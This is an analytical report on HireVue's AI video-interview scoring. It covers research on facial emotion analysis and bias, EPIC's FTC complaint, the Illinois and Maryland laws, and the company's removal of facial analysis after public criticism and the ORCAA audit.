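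HireVue also went beyond the purely statistical claim. Nathan Mondragon, its chief psychologist, told The Washington Post that the software assessed facial movements to determine, for instance, how excited someone seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. Its reports to employers rated "personal stability". These are claims about emotions and traits, so the objection applies to them in full. It also applies to the pre-built assessments, which did not use the employer's own performance data. For the custom models, the question was how much facial data improved predictions of performance, which independent researchers measured only later.

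### Error rates by race, sex and disability

The best-known evidence that commercial face software worked worse for some people than for others is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three programs that guess a person's gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from detecting a raised brow, so we can't assume these rates apply to HireVue. But they show that companies had been selling face software with large errors concentrated in one group.

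In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue tested something closer to what an interview program does. She ran pictures of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion readers, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. On average, Face++ rated black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program rated them as three times as contemptuous, according to her article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. Because the players' actual feelings were unknown, Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Both programs were still more likely to assign the negative emotion to black players. Microsoft's gap closed as the smiles widened, so a black applicant judged by that program would have had to smile more broadly to avoid being marked down for contempt.

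Neither study tested HireVue's software, and the company maintained that it had trained its algorithms on the most diverse set of facial action units available. Outsiders could not check this claim. Raghavan and colleagues explain that some vendors could not thoroughly check their own products either, because they bought facial analysis from specialist firms such as Affectiva.

The adverse impact test that vendors relied on can miss this kind of error. A program could read smiles correctly in one group of applicants and at random in another, yet report smiles at the same rate in both. The two groups would then pass at the same rate, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though passing depended on smiling in one group and on luck in the other. Psychologists call this differential validity, meaning that a test ranks the members of one group better than the members of another. Raghavan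 and colleagues urged vendors to monitor it, and noted that the law's emphasis on pass rates gave them little incentive to do so.

In 2019, the argument that facial analysis disadvantaged disabled applicants rested more on reasoning than on measurement. Barrett and colleagues note that blind people often move their heads and eyes in unusual ways, partly to hear objects and echoes better. HireVue's software scored eye movements at the time, and a model fitted to sighted employees could well have lowered a blind applicant's score because of them. It could well have done the same to someone with a partly paralysed face. HireVue knew of the general problem, since it had applied for a patent in 2018 on a way to detect it.

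Raghavan and colleagues also raise a legal problem. Faces can carry information about an applicant's mental and physical health, which the Americans with Disabilities Act generally prohibits employers from collecting or considering. A model could learn to use signs of illness without the vendor or the employer noticing.

### What vendors told the public

Raghavan and colleagues wanted to know what hiring vendors had disclosed about this. They began with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and added 22 firms from two industry reports. They dropped 39 firms without an English website, then those that handled other parts of hiring, such as job boards, which left 45. Of these, 22 did not obviously use prediction and five disclosed too little to classify. For the remaining 18, the researchers followed every link on the company's website, downloaded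 its white papers and watched its webinars. They wanted only publicly available information, so they did not ask for sales demonstrations.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, and seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance in their own assessments. Only five gave any information about validating that their assessments worked, and two of those merely claimed to have done so. Good&Co, which sold personality questionnaires, published several proper studies, though not of the algorithm that matched applicants to an employer's culture.

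Six of the 18 sold video analysis, including HireVue. All six made some statement about bias or compliance on their websites, but none gave any information about validation. HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". Knockri, another of the six, said its AI was unbiased because its database contained no benchmark of the ideal candidate. 8 and Above profiled applicants on more than 60 traits from a video as short as 30 seconds.

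The survey acknowledges that vendors may have done more than they published. HireVue, for example, could have shown validation studies to clients in private. But applicants and outside researchers could not have seen them, and an employer comparing vendors' websites would have learned much about fairness but almost nothing about accuracy.

### The replies

Some emotion researchers disagreed with Barrett. A long tradition, usually traced to Charles Darwin and associated today with Paul Ekman, treats certain expressions as evolved and shared by all people. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written a rebuttal to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, complaining that she was undermining the evidence for universality in the press instead of making her case in journals. Barrett and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which many emotion researchers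 called the evidence for universal expressions compelling.

This gave hiring vendors little support. In a separate article in the same journal as the review, Keltner, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy also accepted that expressions need not match the six emotions one to one. They wanted researchers to measure the voice, head and body along with the face. HireVue combined faces with voices and words, but it had not published anything to show that the combination identified emotions or traits. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the correlations are above zero and below perfect, so both sides can claim support. Employers need much stronger evidence than a correlation above zero to justify rejecting applicants.

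Research since 2019 has not settled the dispute. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports on photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency and distinctness, even though actors presumably want to be understood. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, still described the conclusions as debated.

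The best evidence for the other side is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which used software to analyse 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to things. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that were associated with differences in reported feelings. This is a larger and richer test than most of those available in 2019, and it makes it harder to argue that faces carry little information about emotion. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to one person, and the study did not cover traits or work.

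Vendors could also appeal to older research in workplace psychology, which had linked interviewees' visual and vocal cues to their later job performance. This was a better defense than universality because it doesn't depend on reading emotion. But when performance is measured by a supervisor's rating, the supervisor may respond to a warm voice and a ready smile just as the interviewer did, so the correlation may partly show that charming people get better reviews for the same work. The research that vendors themselves cited was less relevant. Raghavan and colleagues list a 2010 paper on facial features as signals of personality and health, and a 2017 article on the characteristics of vets and how long they stay in the profession.

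HireVue responded in October 2019, when the Post brought the objections to a general audience. Loren Larsen, the chief technology officer, said that "most AI researchers have a limited understanding" of the psychology of how workers think and behave. He had a point about some of the critics, who were computing researchers with no access to HireVue's performance data. But Barrett and Pollak are psychologists, and workplace psychology's own standards call for validation evidence, which HireVue had not published. Larsen also said algorithms improve hiring the way medicine improves health, but regulators make drug companies run trials before they can sell a drug. HireVue declined to let outsiders audit its system, though Larsen said the company was looking into hiring an independent auditor.

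## October 2019 to 2020: press exposure, a federal complaint and the first state laws

On 22 October 2019 The Washington Post published an investigation of HireVue by its technology reporter Drew Harwell. HireVue had sold automated scoring since 2014 but had explained it mainly to employers. Harwell's article explained it to the public, including job candidates. HireVue's chief psychologist disclosed to Harwell that the face accounted for 29 percent of a score.

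### What applicants told the Post

Harwell talked to about a dozen people who had taken the scored interview, some of whom had got the job. They found it alienating and dehumanizing to have to impress a computer before a company would give them its time. Several people had refused to record an interview, and one said the idea "made my skin crawl".

Nicolette Vartuli, who was studying mathematics and economics at the University of Connecticut, read up on HireVue before she applied for an investment banking job. She used positive keywords and smiled often. She didn't get the job and had no way to learn her score or what had lowered it. She guessed that she had spoken "a little too naturally".

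Sheikh Ahmed, a 25-year-old from Queens, was applying for bank teller jobs and had eight HireVue interviews on the same day. He recorded them in his father's soundproof music studio, with the air conditioning off in case the hum lowered his score. He worried that a high camera would make him look domineering and a low one weak. He also changed his answers slightly each time, hoping the algorithm would score one version well. HireVue did not show applicants their scores, so he could not tell which version did best.

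Other applicants traded tips online, such as sitting in front of a clean white wall. One Reddit user suggested gluing googly eyes to the webcam to make eye contact easier. Duke University's economics department published its own guide to HireVue interviews. Luke Stark, a Microsoft researcher who studied emotion and AI, called the tips "folk theories of algorithms" that gave people some feeling of control. The advice about the wall had some basis, since HireVue's patent application had listed background clutter among the things its software might measure, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the product did so.

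Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, told the Post that applicants' scores were "not relevant" to them. When 1,000 people apply for one job, he said, 999 will be rejected whether or not the company uses AI. That is true, but Vartuli wanted to know whether there was a good reason for the software's choice. The Post reported that HireVue kept its algorithms private partly to protect trade secrets and partly because it didn't always know how the system had picked out a "future top performer".

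Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called the product "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate". Harwell also found clients who liked it. Re:work, a Chicago charity that trains unemployed people for technology jobs, had once let almost anyone into its eight-week course, and many burned out early. It now ranked candidates with HireVue before admitting them, and its head said the scores helped it choose more accurately. An independent audit could have helped settle the disagreement, but HireVue had declined one.

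Many applicants could not tell whether software had scored them, since most of HireVue's clients used only the video platform. *New Obstacle To Landing Job After College*, a January 2020 CNN story carried by CBS News, describes a Duke student, Sarah Ali, who had recorded about eight HireVue interviews but didn't know what part AI had played in any of them. The careers office at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte planned to ask employers directly.

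### EPIC's complaint: the deception claim

On 6 November 2019, fifteen days after the article appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer protection law that prohibits unfair and deceptive trade practices, so EPIC did not need to prove employment discrimination or find a rejected applicant willing to sue. However, the FTC can ignore such complaints.

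According to EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, the deception claim rests on the rule that a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim to them without a "reasonable basis" to support it. The seller must therefore have its evidence before it advertises. A vendor that announces, with no study behind it, that its scores predict sales breaks the rule even if someone later shows that they do.

EPIC applied the rule to HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) quotes an FTC definition of the term that includes technologies that analyse the face "to predict demographic characteristics, expression, or emotions". HireVue scored expressions, so it used facial recognition by that definition, and EPIC argued that the company therefore had no reasonable basis for its denial.

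When HireVue denied using "facial recognition," it meant only identifying someone, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). In HireVue's statement on bias, the admission about "expression recognition" came in the next sentence after the denial. Someone who read both sentences would have known that the software studied faces, which makes deception harder to argue, but someone who saw only the denial could easily have concluded that their face did not affect their assessment.

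In the same statement, HireVue wrote that expressions were "a very small percentage of the characteristics" its models reviewed. That can be true even if the face makes up 29 percent of a score, which is the figure an applicant would want to know. Suppose 250 of a model's 25,000 features describe the face. They are 1 percent of the features, but they can still account for 29 percent of the score if the model weights them heavily.

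HireVue's claim to be "measurably more accurate" than human evaluators was a better target for the reasonable-basis rule than its denial that it used facial recognition, because the FTC could have asked for proof. EPIC did complain that HireVue had not ensured the accuracy or validity of its scores, but it called this unfair and did not allege that the accuracy claim was deceptive. EPIC may have preferred to challenge the denial because HireVue had addressed it to applicants and because the FTC's own definition of facial recognition seemed to contradict it.

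EPIC's recent success against Facebook was a weaker precedent for its HireVue complaint than it looked. In April 2018 EPIC and other consumer groups had complained about Facebook's scanning of photographs for faces. The FTC found in July 2019 that Facebook had broken a 2011 FTC order by deceiving users about how far they could control their facial data, but HireVue was under no such order.

### EPIC's complaint: the unfairness claim

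A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

EPIC alleged two injuries to applicants. The first was to their privacy, because HireVue collected "tens of thousands" of data points about each person and fed them into secret algorithms. EPIC argued that applicants could not consent because they could not know how the company used their data. The second injury was financial, since people lost jobs because of their scores and had to spend time and money looking for others.

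Financial injury was harder to prove because, as Larsen had pointed out, most applicants are rejected under any hiring method. EPIC would have needed evidence that HireVue's scoring screened out applicants whom a sounder method would have chosen, and only HireVue and its clients had the data for that. EPIC also warned that the scores could reflect prejudice about gender, race, sexual orientation or neurological differences. It based much of its case on HireVue's advertising and public statements, which show what the company claimed to measure but not how often it was wrong.

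EPIC argued that applicants could not avoid the injury because 700 companies relied on HireVue's assessments and applicants had no chance to opt out. In fact, 700 was the number of companies using HireVue's video platform, and only about 100 employers used the scoring. Applicants could in principle have applied elsewhere, but EPIC's argument still holds because applicants cannot avoid scored interviews if they cannot tell which ones the software will score.

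On benefits, EPIC said that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting the data and that employers had other, long-established ways to evaluate people. This was too dismissive of a product that had sped up hiring at Hilton. EPIC would have had a stronger case against the facial data alone, since Hilton would have saved as much time without it.

EPIC also relied on two sets of AI principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted one in 2019 with the support of the United States. That set calls for people harmed by an AI system's decision to be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic involved. HireVue's applicants had neither that information nor a way to challenge a decision. The other set, the Universal Guidelines for AI, dates from a 2018 meeting of privacy regulators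 in Brussels. It states that institutions must ensure the "accuracy, reliability, and validity of decisions".

Both sets are voluntary. EPIC argued that the OECD principles were "established public policies", which the FTC Act allows the commission to weigh as evidence of unfairness. The Act does not let the commission make such policies the main ground for a decision, so EPIC still had to prove the injury.

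EPIC asked the FTC to stop HireVue from scoring applicants until it made "substantial changes in business practices", according to Bloomberg Law, and to make it publish its algorithms. Applicants could then have learned which features counted, but outsiders would also have needed employers' performance records to check whether those features predicted good work. An FTC investigation could have been more useful than the remedy EPIC asked for, since the agency can compel a company to hand over its internal studies.

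### HireVue's reply, and no public action from the FTC

HireVue did not respond to reporters when EPIC filed the complaint. By January 2020 it had responded with a statement that called the complaint "without merit" and said the company upheld "the highest levels of rigor and ethics". The statement did not address the individual allegations.

That month Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told CNN that the assessments could include facial expressions but that HireVue used them "very, very little". He might have meant that few clients had models with facial data, or that the data had little weight within each model. The second meaning is hard to reconcile with the 29 percent that HireVue's chief psychologist had given the Post three months before. Either way, the company was playing down a feature it had recently described with some pride.

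HireVue also argued publicly with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had called claims to predict job success "snake oil". According to CBS News' *Job hunters face a new hurdle* (February 2020), HireVue had offered to discuss his concerns privately, and Parker said that Narayanan "rebuffed" the company. Narayanan then gave CBS the emails, which show that he had asked HireVue to make its studies public instead, preferably after peer review. HireVue replied that it was surprised he did not want a one-on-one discussion of the facts and "established science" behind its assessments.

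HireVue had good reasons not to publish the recordings, which showed identifiable people, or the performance records, which belonged to its clients. But it could have published how many people each study covered and how well the scores predicted the performance of people whose data was not used to fit the model, with and without the facial data. This would have answered Narayanan and much of EPIC's complaint without revealing a trade secret or an applicant's face.

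An FTC spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint and said nothing more. In early February 2020 EPIC also petitioned the agency to regulate the use of AI in hiring and other business. The FTC told CBS that it had received both the complaint and the petition. No public action followed, and EPIC's case page still listed none in August 2026, nearly seven years after the complaint. The FTC does not normally announce its investigations, so it may have made inquiries and dropped them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

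Some lawyers wrote as if an investigation had begun. Workforce Bulletin's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI Based Facial Scanning Software*, a law-firm article, described "the HireVue investigation" as in its early stages, though no official source confirmed that there was one. It advised companies using any kind of digital hiring software to proceed with caution. The complaint probably had its effect through advice like this. An employer's lawyer who reads it may tell the personnel department to leave the scoring switched off, and HireVue then loses the sale whether or not the FTC is investigating.

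The complaint also kept HireVue in the news. An archived list of press coverage on EPIC's site has more than 20 entries from 6 November 2019 to the end of February 2020, including reprints, from outlets such as MIT Technology Review, Fortune, Vox and The Wall Street Journal. It has only four from March to the end of 2020. EPIC chose what to list, so this is a rough measure, but most of the public pressure seems to have come within about four months of the Post's article.

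### What Illinois required

Illinois had already passed a law by the time the Post's article appeared. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2557* (2019) shows that Democratic state representative Jaime Andrade filed the bill on 13 February 2019. Both chambers had passed it by 29 May, before Barrett and colleagues published their review of emotional expressions. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 9 August, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. Andrade told the Post that he acted after learning how many applicants never got past the AI stage. He questioned how the software defined a model employee: "Is it a white guy? A white woman ..."

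As filed, Andrade's bill would have required employers to tell applicants in writing that AI might analyse their facial expressions, give them an information sheet, and get their written consent. A Senate amendment in May replaced "facial expressions" with the applicant's "video interview" and dropped the requirement that notice and consent be in writing. The new wording extended the bill to software that scored only words, and it let employers comply without mentioning the face in their notices. The Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to none, and the House accepted the change by 115 to none.

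The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (AIVIA) applies when an employer filling a job based in Illinois asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell each applicant that it may use AI to analyse the video and assess their fitness for the job, explain how the AI works and what "general types of characteristics" it uses, and get the applicant's consent.

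The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant, which would include HireVue. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the interview and any backups within 30 days and tell anyone else with a copy to do the same.

AIVIA prohibits employers from using AI to score applicants without their consent and from sharing their videos carelessly, but it allows facial scoring if applicants consent. A hotel chain hiring in Chicago could have complied by sending applicants a short message saying that software would analyse their words, tone of voice and facial movements to estimate their fitness for the job, with a box to tick for consent. The chain would not have had to say how much the face counted, which movements lowered a score, or whether anyone had checked that the scores predicted anything.

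The law also does not define artificial intelligence, sets no penalty, puts no agency in charge of enforcement, and gives applicants no right to sue. Applicants later turned to Illinois's older Biometric Information Privacy Act, which does let individuals sue. The duty to delete covers the video and its copies, but the text does not mention the score, the measurements the software took from the video, or any model trained on them.

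AIVIA also did not resolve Andrade's own worry that employers would not consider people who refused the assessment. The Act stops an employer from using AI to assess someone who refuses, but it does not require the employer to offer that person another kind of interview, so applicants who need the job have little choice but to consent.

HireVue told the Post that it supported the law. The law placed little burden on the company, because the duties applied to employers and HireVue could write one explanation for all of them to use. Being told that software might score them probably helped applicants more than the explanation did, since people like Sarah Ali had been unable to find out even that.

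The Illinois General Assembly later added a reporting requirement in *Public Act 102-0047*, in force since January 2022. An employer that relies "solely" on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants it selects, those it doesn't, and those it hires. It must report the figures to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity every December, and the department must tell the governor and legislature by the following July whether they show racial bias.

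Suppose an employer reports that 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 50 of 250 black applicants got an in-person interview. The rates are 30 and 20 percent, a ratio of 0.67, which is well below four-fifths and would give the department good reason to ask questions. But if a recruiter watches even some of the recordings, as in the case ORCAA examined, the employer can argue that it does not rely solely on AI and so has nothing to report. The reporting duty also leaves out sex, age and disability, although critics of facial analysis were worried partly about disabled applicants.

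### Maryland and the Post article

Maryland's legislature took up the subject a few months after the Post's article. Delegate Mark Fisher and six colleagues introduced House Bill 1202 on 7 February 2020, and the House Economic Matters Committee heard it on 3 March. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2020) lists Fisher as the only speaker, with two others registered in support and nobody against.

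The legislature's website also holds a 24-page printout of The Washington Post's article, filed with that committee and dated 3 March 2020. It includes some of the 972 readers' comments, the first of which reads "This is truly frightening." The printout has no bill number, but its committee, date and subject match the hearing on House Bill 1202, so it was almost certainly testimony for that bill.

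The committee's copy was the version that the Post had updated on 6 November, so the delegates could also read about the Illinois law and EPIC's complaint, filed that day. The background section of the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020) on the bill has two paragraphs, one summarising the Post's report and the other the Illinois law. The note is the clearest documentary link between the events of these months, although the Illinois law came before the Post's report and was not influenced by it.

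The House passed the bill by 133 votes to none on 12 March, and the Senate by 45 to none on 18 March. It became law without the governor's signature on 8 May, according to Maryland General Assembly records, although Workforce Bulletin's *New Maryland Law Requires Applicant Consent Prior to Using Facial Recognition Technology* gives the date as 11 May. It took effect on 1 October 2020.

Maryland General Assembly's *Labor and Employment* (2020) bars employers from using a "facial recognition service" to create a "facial template" during an applicant's interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state in plain language the applicant's name, the date of the interview, that the applicant consents to facial recognition, and whether the applicant has read the waiver. Unlike Illinois, Maryland requires a signature, but it does not require the employer to explain how the software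 works or to delete anything.

It is doubtful whether the law covered HireVue's software. Lawyers at Ogletree Deakins described it as aimed at AI that analyses applicants' voices and facial expressions, and the legislature's background note suggests the same purpose. However, the Act defines a facial recognition service as technology that analyses facial features "and is used for recognition or persistent tracking of individuals". HireVue's software analysed facial features, but the company had always denied using it to recognise anyone.

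That leaves persistent tracking, which the Act does not define. Software that measures a smile has to follow the applicant's face from frame to frame throughout an answer, and a court might call that tracking. Or it might decide that the phrase means following a person from place to place, the usual meaning of tracking with cameras. Another difficulty is that the Act covers templates made "during" an interview, while HireVue's software could score a recording after the applicant had finished.

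EPIC quoted an FTC definition of facial recognition that includes predicting expressions or emotions from a face, which clearly covers HireVue's product. Maryland's legislators had read about the same product, but their definition depends on recognising or tracking people, so it covers the product only under a strained reading. A cautious employer would have collected the waiver anyway, since it took one signature, but skipping it carried little risk because the Act sets no penalty. The legislature's analysts expected that the state's labour commissioner could handle any investigations within the existing budget.

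## 2020 to January 2021: how HireVue removed facial analysis

In March 2020, while Maryland's legislature was passing its bill on facial recognition in job interviews, HireVue stopped putting facial features into new scoring models, according to SHRM. The company did not announce the change publicly until January 2021.

### The decision and the announcement

In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) wrote that it had taken visual analysis out of all its new assessments "early in 2020". Later that month, chief executive Kevin Parker said the phase-out had begun about a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

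SHRM's date is plausible. Parker was still telling CNN in mid-January 2020 that the assessments could include facial expressions, so HireVue must have decided to remove facial analysis within about two months of that interview. ORCAA's auditors, who worked in April and May 2020, recorded that the phase-out had begun before they started, but they relied on HireVue's account of its progress.

The ten-month delay was probably related to the audit. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published with the press release, HireVue's chief data scientist dated the decision to "earlier this year" (Zuloaga, 2021). That was wrong for a post dated 12 January, so she probably wrote it in 2020 and the company held it until it could publish ORCAA's report, dated 15 December, on the same day. Meanwhile, applicants kept recording interviews without knowing that HireVue no longer thought it worth scoring faces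 in new models.

The press release covered only "new" models. HireVue was removing facial features from existing models one at a time, as each came up for its annual review, and ORCAA described that work as unfinished in December 2020. Parker told SHRM that there were "thousands of customized models". Some older models still scored faces after the announcement. Zuloaga wrote that HireVue would not use visual analysis in its hiring algorithms "going forward", and many readers probably concluded that it had already stopped.

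### A research finding and a public outcry

In the press release, HireVue gave only a scientific reason. Its research had found that software was getting much better at predicting performance from language and that visual analysis no longer added much. It said it had acted "proactively" and did not mention the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission or the press coverage.

Parker was franker with reporters. In Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), he acknowledged that the public outcry was a factor in the decision and said the feature "wasn't worth the concern". He told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of HireVue's expert advisory board, had resigned before the company dropped the feature.

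These accounts are compatible, because Parker described a trade-off between the feature's small value and the trouble it caused. But he also said the feature was "adding some value for customers", which suggests that HireVue might have kept it if nobody had complained.

The scientific reason makes sense in itself. HireVue's early models relied heavily on the particular words people used. By October 2021, according to a HireVue white paper, the company was using RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019 that represents words in context, and had trained it further on interview data. Such a model can match answers that make the same point in different words.

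Suppose an old word-based score and a face score each correlate with job performance at 0.20, and with each other at 0.6. The words alone explain 4 percent of the variance in performance, and adding the face raises that to 5 percent, an improvement of a quarter. If a better language model raises the word score's correlation with performance to 0.30 and nothing else changes, the face adds only 0.06 percentage points, as in the earlier example of incremental validity. The face score is as informative as before, but the word score now captures nearly all of the face score's information about performance.

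Facial data may also never have added much to the predictions. Chen and colleagues, using older language software, had already found that video features did no better than chance at predicting whether raters would recommend hiring someone. HireVue had been selling automated scores since 2014 and could have compared its models with and without facial data at any time. If it did so before 2020, it did not publish the results.

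HireVue's choice of what to remove suggests that the outcry mattered more than the press release implied. Zuloaga wrote that the company's algorithms gained no significant predictive power when it added "non-verbal data" to language data. Nonverbal data includes tone of voice and pauses as well as the face, so the finding applied to voice too. Yet HireVue removed only facial analysis, which the newspapers and the complaint had concentrated on. In February 2021 Zuloaga told SHRM that tone and pauses were still small factors in the models and that the company was reviewing them for bias.

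HireVue later dropped voice analysis too, explaining that variation in tone and pauses was "not adding much additional predictive value", the same reason it had given for dropping facial analysis. The research is more credible because the company eventually acted on all of it, but the order in which it acted still fits Parker's account better than the press release.

ORCAA recorded other reasons. The people it consulted worried that facial scoring made applicants uncomfortable, and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often than others. Nobody knew whether human review would help or hurt these applicants' chances.

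Several years later, in Gene Marks' *How HireVue uses AI to help employers evaluate the skills*, HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, was adamant that bias was not why the company had removed the features. He said they had not made the predictions more accurate. His explanation doesn't contradict Parker, who never said HireVue had found its facial scoring to be biased, but it leaves out the public concern Parker had described.

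Campaigners welcomed the decision but didn't accept HireVue's explanation. EPIC (2021) linked the decision to its complaint against the company and pointed out that HireVue would still analyse applicants' speech and intonation. John Davisson, a senior lawyer at EPIC, told Wired he was surprised because facial analysis had been "a keystone feature of the product they were marketing". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Wired it was far-fetched for software to predict someone's ability, whether from video, audio or text.

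### The study that cannot be found

HireVue's scientific explanation depends entirely on one internal study, which can no longer be found. Zuloaga described it as research on the role of "audio vs visual features" in evaluating candidates, and linked to it with the words "published here". A web address on HireVue's site that appears to have hosted the study now shows the text of Zuloaga's announcement.

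Some conclusions of HireVue's early 2020 research are known from staff statements. Zuloaga wrote that for the "significant majority" of jobs and industries, visual analysis correlated far more weakly with job performance than the other parts of the assessment did. She mentioned some customer-facing roles to SHRM as exceptions.

No public record shows how many people or models the study covered, which employers they came from, or whether "job performance" meant sales figures or a manager's opinion. It is also unclear whether HireVue tested the models on people whose data it had not used to fit them.

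HireVue was doing this research around the time Arvind Narayanan was pressing it to publish its studies. Publishing this one would have helped employers still using the older models, who needed to know whether their jobs were among the exceptions.

The finding is probably right. HireVue had little to gain by announcing that a feature it had sold for years was nearly useless, and the result agrees with what Chen and colleagues had found independently. But HireVue's evidence for it is as hard to check as its earlier evidence that facial analysis helped.

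### From 29 percent to a quarter of one percent

HireVue's figures for how much the face mattered varied widely. The lowest appeared in a Fortune article, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), in which Zuloaga said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Fifteen months earlier, HireVue's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, had said that the face could make up 29 percent of a score.

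| Date | Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before September 2019 | "a very small percentage" | the characteristics a model reviewed | HireVue |
| 2019 | 10 to 30 percent | an applicant's score | EPIC, VentureBeat |
| October 2019 | up to 29 percent | an applicant's score | The Washington Post |
| January 2021 | about 0.25 percent, or 4 percent in customer-facing jobs | a model's predictive power | Kahn |

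The figures are consistent because they are shares of different things. The number of facial features doesn't show how heavily a model weights them. The weight determines how far a smile can move an applicant up or down the ranking. Added predictive power is how much the features improve the employer's forecasts, and it can be close to zero even when the weight is large.

Suppose a model that uses only an applicant's words correlates with job performance at 0.30, which is realistic because HireVue's white paper reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 with various job outcomes. The model explains 9 percent of the variance in performance. If adding nonverbal data increases that figure by a relative 0.25 percent, the model explains 9 × 1.0025, or 9.02 percent, and the correlation rises from 0.300 to 0.3004. A relative increase of 4 percent would bring the variance explained to 9.36 percent. Zuloaga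 did not define "predictive power", so treating it as variance explained is only the most natural reading.

Suppose the software combines a word score and a face score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and gives the words 71 percent of the weight and the face 29 percent. Dana, an invented applicant, scores 1.0 on words and −1.0 on face, so her total is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. Omar, also invented, scores 0.5 on words and 1.0 on face, so his total is 0.355 + 0.29, or about 0.65. Omar ranks above Dana even though she gave better answers.

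Reversals like this can happen throughout the ranking without making the forecasts any better or worse. If the face score is uncorrelated with the word score and has a correlation of only 0.06 with job performance, the combined score's correlation with performance is 0.3004, which matches the improvement of 0.25 percent. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the top 100. If all the scores follow a bell curve, about 27 of the 100 people whom the word score would have picked lose their interviews to others because of how their faces moved. The people who replace them will, on average, do the job no better, so the employer would notice no difference.

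This invented model gives the face too much weight. If HireVue had found the best possible weights, a gain of 0.25 percent would mean that the combined scores were almost identical to the word scores, and only three or four of the 100 places would go to different candidates. The face could then have 29 percent of the weight only if the face score nearly duplicated the word score, with a correlation of about 0.985.

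A correlation of 0.985 between words and faces is hard to believe, even though Zuloaga said that they "align closely". In an audit that HireVue (2021) published, the psychologist Richard Landers reported that HireVue's interview scores correlated at 0.89 when people took two assessments of the same competency on the same day. It would be strange if people's faces matched their words more closely than their scores on two such assessments matched each other.

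If both figures described the same model, it was probably giving the face far too much weight, but they may have described different models. Mondragon said the face "can" make up 29 percent, which may have been the maximum, and Zuloaga's figures came from research with newer language models. The face could also have counted for a lot in a few of the thousands of custom models in use, since the average was for "most cases."

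HireVue did not publicly disclose how much predictive power facial analysis added until after it had decided to drop it. Employers needed that information to decide whether to pay for the feature.

### What ORCAA examined

HireVue declined an independent audit in October 2019, but by April 2020 it had hired ORCAA. The firm was led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had made her one of the best-known critics of unaccountable algorithms.

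ORCAA's audit covered the pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students recruited on campus. After agreeing on this use case and reading HireVue's documents, the auditors interviewed people with a stake in the system, asking, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They put the answers into a grid of stakeholders and concerns, which they call an ethical matrix, and discussed with HireVue which concerns were most serious. Then they and HireVue's specialists drew up a list of tasks for each.

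The people they consulted included HireVue's own data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, one client, and a researcher on fairness in AI. Integrate Advisors represented neuro-atypical candidates, and Jopwell and re:work represented minority candidates. Re:work, the Chicago training charity, knew many job seekers, but it was an odd choice because it was also a HireVue customer that used the scores to choose between them.

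According to VentureBeat, ORCAA did not study HireVue's code or training data. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Zuloaga said that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people. That is a legitimate kind of audit, since interviews can reveal problems nobody would think to look for in the code, but they can't show whether a model predicts anything.

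ORCAA considered validity only as it bore on fairness. It concluded that the models reproduced the scores of human reviewers and psychometric tests, but it gave no figures. It did not examine whether people with high scores later did their jobs well.

The audit also left out custom assessments. HireVue relied mainly on these models for its claims about predicting performance and for any claim that a smile helped in customer-facing work. The audit therefore could not confirm or refute the company's reason for dropping facial analysis. It also could not have prompted the decision, which HireVue had already made.

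### Short answers, accents and people who gave up

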